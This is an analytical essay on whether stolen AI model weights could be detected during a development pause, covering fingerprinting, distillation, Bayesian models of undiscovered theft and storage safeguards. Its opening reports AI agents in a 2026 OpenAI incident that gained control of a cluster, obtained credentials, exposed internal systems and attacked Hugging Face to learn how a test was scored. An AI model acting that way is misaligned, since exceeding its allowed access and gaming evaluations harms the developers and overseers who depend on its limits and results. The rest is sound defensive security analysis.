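By early August 2026, the newsletter essay *…but have the weights left the server?* had argued that OpenAI should have to show that its model had not made a copy of itself that was running on somebody else's computer. The writer didn't think such a copy was likely, but wanted OpenAI to give independent experts as much evidence as possible, and wanted the public to demand the same after every escape.

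OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, does not establish whether weights were stolen. Its section on attacks against OpenAI's own systems describes how agents gained full control of a cluster on 19 July and obtained credentials for other services. Neither that section nor the detailed timeline at the end of the report mentions weights.

The section on OpenAI's response does mention the weights. OpenAI locked down the weights of the internal research model that led the attack and of related models. It then moved saved versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. These steps protect the copies OpenAI still has, but would have no effect on an unencrypted copy that had already left its systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary released the same day, mentions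 that the company quarantined the main model's weights and was tightening access to weights generally. It also doesn't say whether a copy had left.

There are good reasons to think the agents took no model weights. They were trying to pass a test, and METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it was scored. The cluster the agents controlled ran the virtual machines used in testing, and the weights may have been on separate machines. The largest file size given in the technical report is 731 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of a two-terabyte model, and the agents were bringing that file into OpenAI.

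The agents' motives don't rule out a human thief, though. On 19 July the agents created public entry points that may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. They had also stored credentials and other material in an outside account, and some of it was publicly accessible. Someone who found these could have had a different goal from the agents. The technical report doesn't describe any outsider using them, and nothing in it suggests that the weights were accessible.

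To establish whether a copy of the weights left, OpenAI would need to show where it stored every copy, who or what opened each one between April and late July, and how much data left each location. It may already have this evidence. Until independent experts can examine it, the public has reasons to doubt that a copy left, but no proof that none did.

### New clues and lost evidence

A later investigation can find a theft that an earlier one missed, because investigators learn what to look for. After FireEye published the traces of the SolarWinds hack in December 2020, other SolarWinds customers could search their network records from that spring for those traces. Customers that had deleted the records could still see that they had installed the tampered update, but they were less likely to find out whether the hackers had used it.

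Evidence of a theft can also come from outside the company. In December 2016 Yahoo announced that somebody had stolen data from more than a billion accounts in August 2013. It had learned of the theft after law enforcement gave it files that a third party claimed were Yahoo data. In October 2017, after receiving new intelligence, the company concluded that the theft had affected all three billion of its accounts.

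Evidence occasionally survives by luck. In 2017, researchers from King's College London and the security company Kaspersky described a server that hackers had used in 1998 during a long campaign against the US government. A retired administrator had kept the machine, and the researchers used its logs to compare the hackers' tools with those of a group still active almost 20 years later.

Evidence of a theft often disappears over time. Logs expire, companies replace old machines, and employees leave or forget why they did something. Suppose investigators with complete records could recognise 40 percent of thefts in the first year of a pause and, as their methods improve, 80 percent by the fifth. If only 30 percent of the first-year records survive until then, their chance of finding a first-year theft falls from 40 percent to 24 percent. If the developer had preserved all the records, the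 chance would have risen to 80 percent.

Preserving all the evidence creates a security problem, because a memory copy from a server running the model can contain the weights, and so can an image of a disk that stores them. The developer then has to guard the evidence as carefully as the model, and any later investigation has to consider whether somebody stole the weights from the evidence store.

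## Would a stolen model give itself away when it is used?

A developer's records can show only how a copy of its model left its systems, but the thief may leave further traces by using the copy. If the thief publishes it, sells it or offers it as an online service, the developer can test it and has a fair chance of recognising it. But if a state runs the copy only on closed computers, the developer can't test it, and the parties to a pause have to rely on indirect signs, such as a sudden improvement in that state's AI, which can have several other causes.

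### Comparing the files

A thief who publishes the weights gives the developer the most evidence. An exact copy has the same hash as the original, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so the developer needs a comparison that still works on an altered copy. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) compares singular values and eigenvalues, which are numbers calculated from the model's weights. The paper reports that this method still recognises a model after somebody has trained it further, rounded its weights to save space or deleted some of them.

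This comparison requires the suspect file, but a thief who sells access to the model over the internet keeps the file and sends out only answers.

### Trigger phrases

A developer that prepares before the theft can still identify a stolen model from its answers. The developer trains the model to give a particular answer to a secret phrase, and later types the phrase into the suspect service. Banerjee suggests this as one way for a developer to recognise its model if a state publishes or serves it. Researchers call such a feature a model fingerprint.

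The planted answer has to be unusual enough that other models won't give it by chance. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinary-looking English phrase and rank the words the model might write next. They skip the most likely words, which together account for 80 percent of the probability, pick one of the next three at random, and train the model to give that word. Because the choice is random and secret, an unrelated model has at most a one in three chance of matching it, and usually far less.

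Strong evidence requires many matches. If the developer tries 100 phrases on an unrelated model, the chance that more than 60 produce the planted answer is below one in a million, according to Nasery and colleagues' formula.

The researchers put 24,576 phrases into a Llama model with 8 billion weights without significantly reducing its performance. A developer needs many phrases because each may work only once. Whoever runs the copy can find the phrase in the service's logs and block it.

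### Do the marks survive further training?

A thief will probably fine-tune the copy (train it further), if only to remove its safety training. In Nasery and colleagues' own test, 77 percent of 1,024 phrases still worked after fine-tuning on a common set of instructions.

A later comparison was less favourable. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) put six kinds of fingerprint into a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and fine-tuned it on four datasets, including the one Nasery and colleagues had used. Nasery and colleagues' method did not identify the model in any of the four cases. Four other older methods succeeded in one, two, three and four cases, and Sun and colleagues' new method succeeded in all four. The comparison used a different model from the original test. A method also passed only if it found enough evidence for a firm verdict, so some of the phrases may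 have survived the fine-tuning.

*DNF* (2026) also found that after two more rounds of fine-tuning, none of one older method's phrases still worked, while all of another's did. A developer can test its marks against the training it expects, but a thief may train the model differently.

The new method in Sun and colleagues' comparison trains the model to build the last sentence of its answers to maths questions from a private set of patterns of meaning, instead of using secret phrases. To test a suspect model, the developer asks it 100 ordinary maths questions and counts the answers that follow a pattern. More than 22 such answers count as a match, a threshold meant to keep the risk of a false match below one in 1,000. The three marked models followed a pattern in 96 to 100 of their answers. The thief would have difficulty blocking the questions because they look like any customer's.

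Training a new model on the original's answers, a technique called distillation, also passes on the habit. Sun and colleagues trained a new model on 1,000 answers, only 5 percent of them to maths questions, and it followed a pattern in 57 of 100 test answers. A match therefore shows that the suspect learned from the original, but not that anyone copied the weights. The five older methods never identified a distilled model in this experiment, so a working trigger phrase is stronger evidence of a stolen copy.

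### Testing a model that carries no mark

Some tests work even if the developer planted nothing in the model. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a test based on multiple-choice questions that the original consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model doesn't. The researchers put 40 such questions to the suspect model and count the shared mistakes. In 770 comparisons among 56 public models, the method recognised 87.8 percent of related models and wrongly flagged 1 percent of unrelated ones.

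The same researchers retested the method from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), which had originally found 80 to 90 percent of derived models. In the retest, it found 19.4 percent at the 1 percent false-alarm rate. Much of the difficulty came from differences in how models expect questions to be formatted. When every model received plain text, the best older method found 81.6 percent and Stemma found 89.8 percent.

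Even a 1 percent error rate produces about ten false matches if a developer checks 1,000 unrelated models. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their score as the only proof. They count distilled models as "related" and assume that nobody is trying to avoid recognition. Most of their questions come from one public set, so a thief could train the copy to answer those questions differently.

A more demanding test uses the order of the original model's training texts. Models retain recent texts slightly better than earlier ones. Developers usually shuffle the texts, so an independently trained model should show no trace of that order. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 fine-tuned models in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. In all but six cases, an independent model would have had at most a one in 100 million chance of matching the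 order so well. The three weakest results came from models that further training had made considerably worse at predicting text, so removing this trace may also make a stolen model worse.

### Recognising the model's writing

If the thief keeps the model private but publishes its output, the developer may be able to test the text. Many large models are divided into parts called experts, only a few of which process each token. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes training a few secretly chosen experts to prefer words from a secret list. The developer later runs a suspicious text through its own copy of the model to see where those experts would have been active, then checks whether words from the list appear at those points more often than expected.

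Across eight models, the method recognised 92.5 percent of marked texts at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, this fell to 60–66 percent. For text from distilled models, it was about 80 percent. Another mark of this kind, from *OpenMarkX* (2025), faded further. It was detectable in 70 percent of texts after 300 steps and 37 percent after 1,500, even with a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

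These marks help only if the thief took a marked version. Te Lintelo and colleagues assume that the thief doesn't have the unmarked original. An employee spying for a foreign state might well be able to take the original, or steal the secret list along with the weights.

Kuditipudi and colleagues can also test text without a mark, but their cheaper method needs several hundred thousand tokens. Their more sensitive method worked on a few hundred, but it requires the developer to repeat the last part of training several times with the texts in a different order. That would be expensive for a frontier model, and the rules of a pause might forbid it.

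| Test | What the developer needs from the suspect | What it needs from before the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the weights | The file | The original weights |
| Trigger phrases | Answers to secret phrases | A model trained to respond to them |
| Shared mistakes | Answers to multiple-choice questions | The original model |
| Training order | Responses to the original's training texts | A record of the order |
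| Marked writing | Enough of its text | A mark in the stolen version |

A state that uses the copy only for its own research, on computers no outsider can reach, provides nothing listed in the middle column. The developer can't query the copy to test it, and may not even know the copy exists.

If a test does become possible, its results will be easier to interpret for a withheld model than for a public one, because outsiders normally can't query a withheld model and so can't easily distil it. A match could still have explanations other than stolen weights. One of the developer's partners may have shared the model's answers, or the rival may have distilled an older public model from the same family. The developer could check the second possibility by running the same test with the older model.

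### Why a sudden gain is ambiguous

When the parties can't test a rival's model, they may still notice that the rival has improved faster than they expected. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised observers in this way in January 2025, when its R1 model seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. Observers argued over whether DeepSeek had found a fundamentally better method, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

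Another explanation gained support in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google reported similar attempts against Gemini.

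MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges, focusing on programming and the use of software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and such grades can serve as the reward signal for training another model. All three companies used commercial services that ran networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the collection requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

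Toner (2026), who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but can't copy a whole model. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up with American ones, and she credited the Chinese companies with genuine innovation. She also warned that American developers are vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

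Access to chips is another possible cause. A senior US official said in February that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. Chinese companies have also rented computing power abroad and carried training data to data centres in Southeast Asia. According to Just Security, outsiders can hardly measure how much any one distillation campaign improved a model.

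A rival can also gain from a leaked method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that some valuable techniques can be revealed by a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Such a leak could make a rival's training much more efficient without anyone stealing the weights.

A rival's sudden gain could have at least five causes, alone or in combination: its own ideas, distillation, leaked methods, more chips and stolen weights. Anthropic could count the exchanges with Claude because they passed through its own service, but it would have no comparable record of a stolen copy running elsewhere. Proof of distillation can make a theft harder to find, because investigators with one good explanation may stop looking for another.

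A different mark could help distinguish distillation from theft. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes how to choose a model's words so that any model trained on its answers picks up a detectable preference. At the same answer quality, the method reduced the expected rate of false matches from 9 percent to 1 percent. Because the developer adds this mark while the model is writing and it isn't part of the weights, a distilled model should carry it but a simple stolen copy should not. But a thief who has both the weights and some of the model's answers could produce a model with both kinds of trace.

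The size of the gain wouldn't prove theft either. In the 36-month example, the state working at double speed has done 18 months' work by month 12, so it is six months ahead of the parties' forecast. Published estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones already differ by several months. Even if the state published its best model, the parties might attribute much of an unexpected six-month advance to a poor estimate.

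### Hacking skill and computing demand

A state that steals a model with exceptional hacking ability may start to break into systems it previously couldn't. A general improvement in its hacking would be weak evidence of theft, because the state could have trained a better model of its own or recruited better hackers. A series of attacks using unpublished flaws that the withheld model had found would be a more specific clue. Even then, the hackers might have found the same flaws themselves or stolen a list of them from one of the developer's partners. A careful state would also save such attacks for important targets, and the victims may take months to notice them.

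Running many copies of a stolen model takes chips and electricity, and satellites can photograph a large data centre. But from outside, a data centre running a stolen model looks much like one running a legal model. Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad also make estimates of total computing power harder to interpret. A stronger sign would be a company suddenly taking many chips away from paying customers without announcing a new product, but it could be training its own next model.

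### Intercepted messages and defectors

The staff who run a stolen model can expose the theft in ways their equipment can't. They need to know something about the model, and they have to report to their superiors. An intercepted message could show that the model came from a particular company, much as decrypted telegrams exposed Klaus Fuchs.

Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave French intelligence thousands of documents in 1981 and 1982. They showed how systematically the Soviet Union was stealing Western technology, and France shared them with the United States. A similar source inside an AI project could tell the parties which model the state had, when it got the model and how it was using it. But the parties can't count on finding such a source within three years, especially if the state tells only a few dozen people where the model came from.

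A human source can also be wrong or lie. An Iraqi asylum seeker code-named "Curveball" told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used his claims to argue for the 2003 invasion, and he later admitted that he had made them up. A false report of stolen weights could destroy a pause, just as any other mistaken suspicion could.

A genuine report might be hard to use too. If a government publishes it, the rival may identify the source. If the government keeps it secret, the other parties have to accept the accusation on trust.

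### Would the thief stay quiet?

Some thieves would gain from using a model openly. A company could earn money and attract users, and activists might publish the weights on principle. Banerjee doubts a state like Russia could profit from selling public access to a stolen model, because OpenAI has more chips and lower costs. He assumes the robbed developer would also release its best model and win the customers back.

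A pause weakens this last argument, since the developer has promised to hold that model back. The thief could then offer something that customers can't buy anywhere else.

A state still has strong reasons to keep the theft secret. Exposure would damage the state's diplomatic relations. Banerjee also expects the developer to tighten its security, so the thief might get only one chance, though he thinks there may be many because security is hard. During a pause, a state that wants to overtake the parties also needs them to keep pausing.

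The state could try to get both benefits by using the stolen model to train a new one and publishing that under its own name. This would avoid tests that look for an exact copy, but a model trained this way can still carry traces of the original. If the stolen model had carried te Lintelo and colleagues' mark, the mark would still identify about 80 percent of the new model's texts.

A criminal group that wants customers is therefore more likely to expose itself to the developer's tests than a state that wants faster AI research, even though the state is the greater threat to the pause.

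### Does a pause make a gain easier to notice?

If the leading developers pause, their models should stop improving. A party that releases a much better model has either broken its promise or obtained the model from someone else, and the others can demand an explanation. An outsider's progress is also easier to judge, because the best public models are a fixed standard for comparison.

The timing of an outsider's progress could then help show whether it had stolen a model. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months. If an outsider starts seven months behind a withheld model and keeps working at the same speed, it should match that model around month 7 of the pause. A much earlier match, such as in month 2, would be suspicious. Distillation would also be a less convincing explanation if the outsider's model were much more capable than every model it could have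 queried.

But a pause may make other innocent explanations more likely. Toner points out that researchers often take secret methods to new employers. A pause could encourage some of them to leave for companies that are still training new models, and those companies would improve without stealing any weights. Outsiders might also get chips that paused developers no longer need.

The comparison also works only for gains that the rival shows. A state with a stolen model can keep releasing products at the expected pace and use the better model only inside its laboratories. In the 36-month example, its public models could look ordinary until it finished the dangerous system in month 27.

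## How much does it mean that no theft has been found?

If the parties to a pause have heard of no theft, they have some reason to think the weights are safe. The strength of that reason depends on how likely they were to hear about a theft if one had happened. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much the lack of reports should lower the probability of a theft. For stolen weights the inputs are guesses, so the resulting percentages are illustrations rather than estimates. The calculations still show which guesses matter most, and when further years without a reported theft stop being reassuring.

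### Bayes' rule

If thieves copy the withheld model in 220 of 1,000 five-year pauses, and the developers discover half of these thefts, then 110 pauses have a known theft and 890 don't. Thieves still copied the model in 110 of those 890. The chance of a theft in a pause with no known theft is therefore about 12 percent, down from 22 percent before the pause.

In general, let p be the chance that somebody steals the weights during the pause, and d the chance that the parties discover the theft by the end. If they have discovered nothing, the chance of a theft is

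p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The numerator of this fraction is the probability that a theft occurred and nobody discovered it. The denominator is the probability of silence, meaning no confirmed theft, whether or not one occurred. A false alarm that staff have investigated and cleared still counts as silence.

| Chance of discovering a theft (d) | Chance of a theft after silence, if p is 22% |
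|---|---|
| 0% | 22% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 2.7% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

If a theft had a 20 percent chance of being detected, finding none hardly changes the estimated chance that one occurred. If detection was 90 percent likely, finding none cuts that estimate to about an eighth of what it was. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites roughly 90 percent as the target in international safeguards for detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft as it could with uranium.

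A pause might also rely on much weaker monitoring. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause between two countries, either of which might secretly resume development. In the main example, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating has only a 32 percent chance of exposing cheating by the weaker country within the 12 months it needs to catch up. The average time to discovery is about 31 months. This monitoring is still a deterrent because a country that is caught loses more than it could expect to gain.

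Gan's model covers secret development, not theft, but it shows that monitoring can be good enough to deter violations even when finding none is nearly useless as evidence that none occurred. If monitoring has a 32 percent chance of detecting a theft, finding none lowers the probability that one occurred only from 22 percent to 16 percent. Deterrence, if it works, lowers the initial 22 percent, and the parties have to judge by how much from the thief's incentives. By Gan's formula, keeping the chance of missing a breakout to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring.

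For everyone except the developer that owns the weights, d also depends on the chance that the developer discloses a theft it finds. If the developer discovers half of all thefts and reports 60 percent of those, the other parties hear about 30 percent. When they have heard of no theft, the chance that one has happened is still 16 percent, compared with 12 percent for a developer that has found none.

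### Can silence be a bad sign?

Yudkowsky's reasoning in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* implies that finding no theft should make theft seem less likely, though a suspicious government might argue that it shows how skilled the thieves are. The essay discusses a notorious argument of this kind by Earl Warren, later governor of California. In February 1942 he told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all, because he believed they were waiting to strike together. Yudkowsky objects that a lack of sabotage is even more likely if there are no saboteurs, so it must lower the chance that they exist.

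Some readers thought this was unfair to Warren, since officials had secret intelligence about Japanese spying. Others added that silence can make a secret organisation less likely to exist, but also make it more likely that any that does exist is disciplined.

The same applies to stolen weights. Suppose that careless thieves carry out 110 of the 220 thefts and careful thieves the other 110. If the developers discover 90 percent of the careless thefts and 10 percent of the careful ones, they still discover half overall, and finding no theft still lowers the chance that one occurred to 12 percent. But careful thieves carried out 99 of the 110 undiscovered thefts. The party should therefore worry less about theft in general, and almost all its remaining worry should be about the thieves its defences are worst at catching.

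### Silence over several years

A single value of d does not account for time. By the end of a five-year pause, a developer has had years to discover a theft from the first month but only days to discover one from the last week. Each extra year also gives thieves more opportunities to steal the weights.

In a simple model, thefts happen at a constant rate of *a* per year, and once a theft has happened, the owner discovers it at a constant rate of *b* per year. With *a* = 0.05, the chance of a theft is about 5 percent in one year and 22 percent in five. With *b* = 1, the average discovery delay is one year, slightly shorter than the 393 days in the BRICKSTORM cases.

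The chance that nobody has stolen the weights by year T is e^(−aT), where e is about 2.718. For a theft to be still undiscovered at that point, the thief must have struck at some earlier date and then escaped notice until T. Adding up the chances for every possible date gives

S = a(e^(−aT) − e^(−bT)) / (b − a)

Given silence, the chance of a theft is therefore

S / (S + e^(−aT))

Bayes' rule again gives the chance that a theft has happened when none has been found. It is the probability of an undiscovered theft divided by the total probability of finding no theft, either because one went undiscovered or because none happened. If a is 0.05 and b is 1, the chance is 3.1 percent after one year, 4.7 percent after three, and 5.0 percent after both five and ten.

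The chance of an undiscovered theft levels off at a/b because each month adds a chance of a new theft but also a chance of discovering an old one, and the two effects eventually balance. Most of the remaining doubt is about thefts from the past year or so. If the developer took 31 months on average to discover a theft, as in Gan's example, the chance would level off at 13 percent instead.

The balance exists only if b is greater than a. If thefts happen faster than the owner discovers them, the chance that a theft has happened keeps rising towards 100 percent, even if nobody reports one.

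Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to decide whether a country is free of a disease. In *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009) studied polio in Australia, where doctors look for the virus in children with sudden paralysis. Most infected people never become paralysed, so surveillance can easily miss a small outbreak. If one person in 100,000 had the virus, a month of surveillance would have an 8.2 percent chance of detecting it. Five years without a detection would raise the probability that Australia was free of polio at that level from 50 percent to 96.9 percent.

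If only one person in a million had the virus, the monthly chance of detecting it would be 0.9 percent, and the same five years would raise confidence that the country was free of it from 50 percent to 56.5 percent. A single careful theft of weights may be closer to this harder case. Even in the easier case, more waiting would have added almost no confidence, because the virus could be imported again. Australia had recorded one imported case in 30 years, and at that rate the chance of an unnoticed infection levels off at about 3 percent.

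### Thefts that nobody can discover

In the model so far, the owner eventually discovers every theft. But an employee might carry an encrypted drive out as part of the job, or a spy might delete the only logs and never show the copy to anyone. If a theft leaves nothing to find, the fact that no one has found it is not evidence that it didn't happen.

Suppose that half of all thefts are of this kind. The chance of an undiscovered theft is then half of S plus half of 1 − e^(−aT), where 1 − e^(−aT) is the chance that any theft has happened. The table compares this with the two extremes, again with a = 0.05 and b = 1. For simplicity, it counts only the first theft.

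| Years of silence | Owner can discover every theft | Half are undiscoverable | All are undiscoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 9.6% | 14% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 14% | 22% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 26% | 39% |

In the middle column, the chance no longer levels off, because undiscoverable thefts accumulate. Each year without a discovered theft is still mild evidence that nobody has stolen the weights, but it is also another year in which somebody could have stolen them without leaving a trace. The second effect is larger, so the parties should be more worried after ten such years than after five.

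Faster discovery does little to help. If the average delay fell from a year to six months, the chance of an undetected theft after five years with none found would fall from 14 to 13 percent. About 84 percent of the risk remaining after those five years comes from thefts that the developer would never discover, and more of the same monitoring can't reduce that part. Cutting the share of such thefts from half to a quarter would lower the chance to 10 percent.

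### How likely is a theft in the first place?

The value a = 0.05 is optimistic if a leading state makes the theft a priority. A participant in an online discussion of how AI companies should prepare for much faster research called for "state-proof" security, meaning that even a top-priority Chinese operation would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. He thought this roughly matched SL5. An 80 percent chance of no theft in two years corresponds to about 0.11 thefts per year, and a 90 percent chance to about 0.053.

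Another participant, who had worked in formal security, replied that nobody would get 80 percent protection for two years against such an attacker. This critic was at first thinking of a project ranked alongside the survival of the Chinese state, while the first participant meant one of the three hacking operations that China prioritised most that year. RAND compares an operation of this class to 1,000 leading experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The critic still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file in use from such an operation for two years, and that the only protection was not to create the file. He also doubted that any company would accept the isolation that SL5 requires.

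Neither participant offered data, and the "could plausibly thwart" with which Thiergart and colleagues describe SL5 is much vaguer than a percentage.

The table shows how the disagreement matters for a five-year pause in which no theft has been found, assuming thefts take one year to discover on average. The last row is an invented case for readers who agree with the critic.

| Chance of holding out for two years | Theft rate per year (a) | Chance of a theft after five silent years, if the owner can discover every theft | If half are undiscoverable |
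|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.053 | 5.2% | 15% |
| 80% | 0.11 | 11% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.35 | 34% | 72% |

The public estimates place leading developers well below SL5, which is a reason to choose one of the table's lower rows. But the table assumes that a state is making a top-priority effort throughout the pause. If China has the mixed incentives that Lohn describes, it may make a smaller effort or none, which would lower the average rate.

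In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage is more hopeful about what security can achieve. He argues that model weights are unusually well suited to protection because the files are huge and hardly anyone needs direct access. He points out that governments have kept nuclear weapons out of terrorists' hands, and that the companies behind secure internet connections routinely protect secret keys worth billions to a thief. But he is describing what developers could build with government help. He expects that the gradual improvements companies think they can afford won't stop sophisticated states from stealing the very powerful systems he foresees.

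The choice of *a* matters most when detection is weak. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* describes 22 years of surveillance on an island where nobody had found the bacterium. If an infection would affect 1 percent of the koalas, confidence that the island is free of it falls from 96.5 to 38.9 percent as *a*, the assumed yearly risk of introduction, rises from 1 to 20 percent. If an infection would affect 5 percent of them, and so be easier to find, confidence falls only from 99.9 to 96.7 percent. A developer could therefore leave the argument about *a* unresolved if its detection is excellent, but not if it is poor.

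Epidemiologists often have to assume the rate too. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants* first used yearly risks of 1 and 5 percent for a viral disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia. When the disease returned to Georgia in 2024, eight years after the previous outbreak, the researchers added another value.

A party can also use the lack of discovered thefts to judge which value of a is more likely. Suppose it first considers rates of 0.05 and 0.35 equally likely. If the owner can discover every theft, five years without a discovery lower the chance that the higher rate is correct from 50 to 25 percent, because at that rate somebody would probably have discovered a theft by then. If half of all thefts are undiscoverable, the chance falls only to 41 percent.

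### Several developers together

A coordinated pause can fail because of a theft from any one of its members. Suppose five developers hold comparable models and each has a 14.4 percent chance (the earlier 14 percent before rounding) of an undiscovered theft after five years with no theft found. If the thefts are independent, the chance that all five models are safe is 0.856⁵, or about 46 percent. The chance of at least one theft is therefore about 54 percent, even though each developer's own weights are probably safe.

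Even with the more favourable figure of 5 percent each, the chance of at least one theft is about 22 percent. The government in the earlier example would leave a pause if it thought the chance that a rival was secretly exploiting a stolen model was more than 20 percent. If every thief secretly exploited its copy, the government would leave under either figure.

*African Swine Fever Re-Emerging in Estonia* uses this formula for a pig disease that could enter any of 15 counties. A 10 percent chance in each county gives a chance of at least 79 percent for the whole country.

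Real developers are not equally secure, and a thief can choose the weakest. If one of five developers has a 40 percent chance of an undiscovered theft and the other four have 5 percent each, the chance of at least one undiscovered theft is 51 percent. Making the four stronger developers perfectly secure would lower it only to 40 percent.

The developers' risks of theft aren't independent. Brundage notes that companies often use some of the same software, such as Kubernetes, which manages programs across large groups of machines. A flaw in a shared program could let the same thief into several companies. In the extreme case, a thief who robs one of the five developers robs them all. Compared with independent risks, the chance of at least one theft then falls from 54 percent to 14 percent, but the chance that the thief has all five models rises from about 0.006 percent to 14 percent.

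Finding no theft is also weaker evidence that none occurred when developers' monitoring has the same weaknesses. If five developers use different tools and share their findings, one discovery can lead the others to search for the same thief, so it means more when all five find nothing. But if all five rely on the same tool and it can't detect a certain method of theft, five developers finding nothing is hardly more reassuring than one.

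### How far can the model be trusted?

The rates are unlikely to stay constant for years. Thieves may try harder as the withheld model becomes more valuable to them, or as AI improves their hacking tools. Suppose a starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.05 each year, reaching 0.25 in the fifth year. If half of all thefts are undiscoverable, the chance that a theft has occurred after five years with none found is then 41 percent, compared with 14 percent if a stays at 0.05. Better security could instead lower that chance.

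A discovery can also come too late to be useful. In Gan's example, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time the weaker country needs to catch up shrinks from 12 months at the start to less than 6 in month 24. With unchanged monitoring, the chance of discovering its secret programme in time would fall from 32 percent to about 17 percent. A stolen model that speeds up research would leave even less time to discover the programme.

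The chance that a theft will come to light in a given month probably falls once the logs have expired, and it may jump if a defector arrives or another victim publishes the thief's methods. A constant b leaves out these changes, so a theft from four years ago is treated as just as likely to come to light next month as one from last week.

The hardest number to obtain is d for a leading state, and there seems to be no public measurement of it. Staged theft tests measure detection only for the methods the testers try, and published dwell times omit intrusions that nobody has found.

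Polio researchers have much better data, and a lack of detected cases has still misled them. Nigeria detected no wild poliovirus for almost two years after July 2014. One modelling study, based on data up to March 2015, put the chance that the virus was gone at 84 percent, and the chance of detecting a case by the end of 2015 if it was still circulating at more than 99 percent. Nobody detected a case by then, but Nigeria detected the virus again in July 2016.

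*Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) re-examined this period with a more detailed model, which estimated detection separately for each of Nigeria's 774 local areas and included wastewater tests. It put the probability that the virus was gone at 85 percent after 23 months without a detection. One failure doesn't refute that figure, since a judgement made with 85 percent confidence should be wrong about one time in seven. The earlier forecast of more than 99 percent, which depended on how well surveillance worked, is harder to defend. By August 2020, after a longer period without detections, the newer model's figure had reached 98 percent, and Nigeria has found no wild poliovirus of that type since 2016.

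Those researchers knew roughly how many infections cause paralysis and how often laboratories miss the virus. Nobody has comparable figures for spies who steal model weights, and finding no thefts does little to provide them. With a = 0.05, the chance of five years without a discovery is 82 percent if the owner can discover every theft and 100 percent if it can discover none. After five such years, two parties that disagree about the developer's defences can therefore put the chance of a theft at 5 percent and 22 percent, with almost no new evidence about which of them is right.

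## How can a pause be designed for thefts it cannot rule out?

The parties to a pause may never agree on how likely an undetected theft is, but they can design the pause to keep working after some thefts. They can give thieves less opportunity, keep the records a later investigation would need, agree in advance how to respond to a suspicion, and limit what anyone could do with a stolen copy. Each of these measures requires the parties to spend money, lose research time or give up some secrecy, and none can recover a stolen copy.

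### Fewer copies, used less often

The easiest step is to find every copy of the withheld model and delete the ones nobody needs. Besides the copies on the servers that run the model, a developer may have backups, copies at cloud companies, and versions saved during training, which may be almost as capable as the finished model. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require free access to the full weights, so most staff can work through an interface that answers questions but makes the weights hard to copy.

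The developer can also run the model less often. The table uses the simple theft model from the previous section, with 0.05 thefts per year, an average of one year to discover a theft, and half of all thefts undiscoverable. It assumes, optimistically, that nobody can steal the weights while they are in storage.

| Use of the model during a five-year pause | Chance of a theft after five silent years |
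|---|---|
| Runs all the time | 14% |
| Runs a fifth of the time, spread evenly | 3% |
| Runs for the first year, then goes into storage | 2.5% |

These figures leave out thefts before the pause. If the developer had already run the model for a year and put it into storage on the first day of the pause, the chance would still be about 2.5 percent five years later. Almost all of that chance comes from undiscoverable thefts in the year before the pause, which no later precaution can undo.

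### Offline storage with a split key

The developer can store the weights encrypted on drives with no network connection, so that a thief needs both a drive and the key. To avoid trusting one person with the key, the developer can split it among several holders, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line y = 7 + 5x. Each holder gets one point on the line, at x = 1, 2 or 3, where y is 12, 17 or 22. Any two holders can redraw the line and find the key at x = 0. A single holder can't, because a line through one point could have any value at x = 0. Real software uses much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point gives no hint of the key. If recovery should take three holders, the developer uses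 a parabola, which three points determine.

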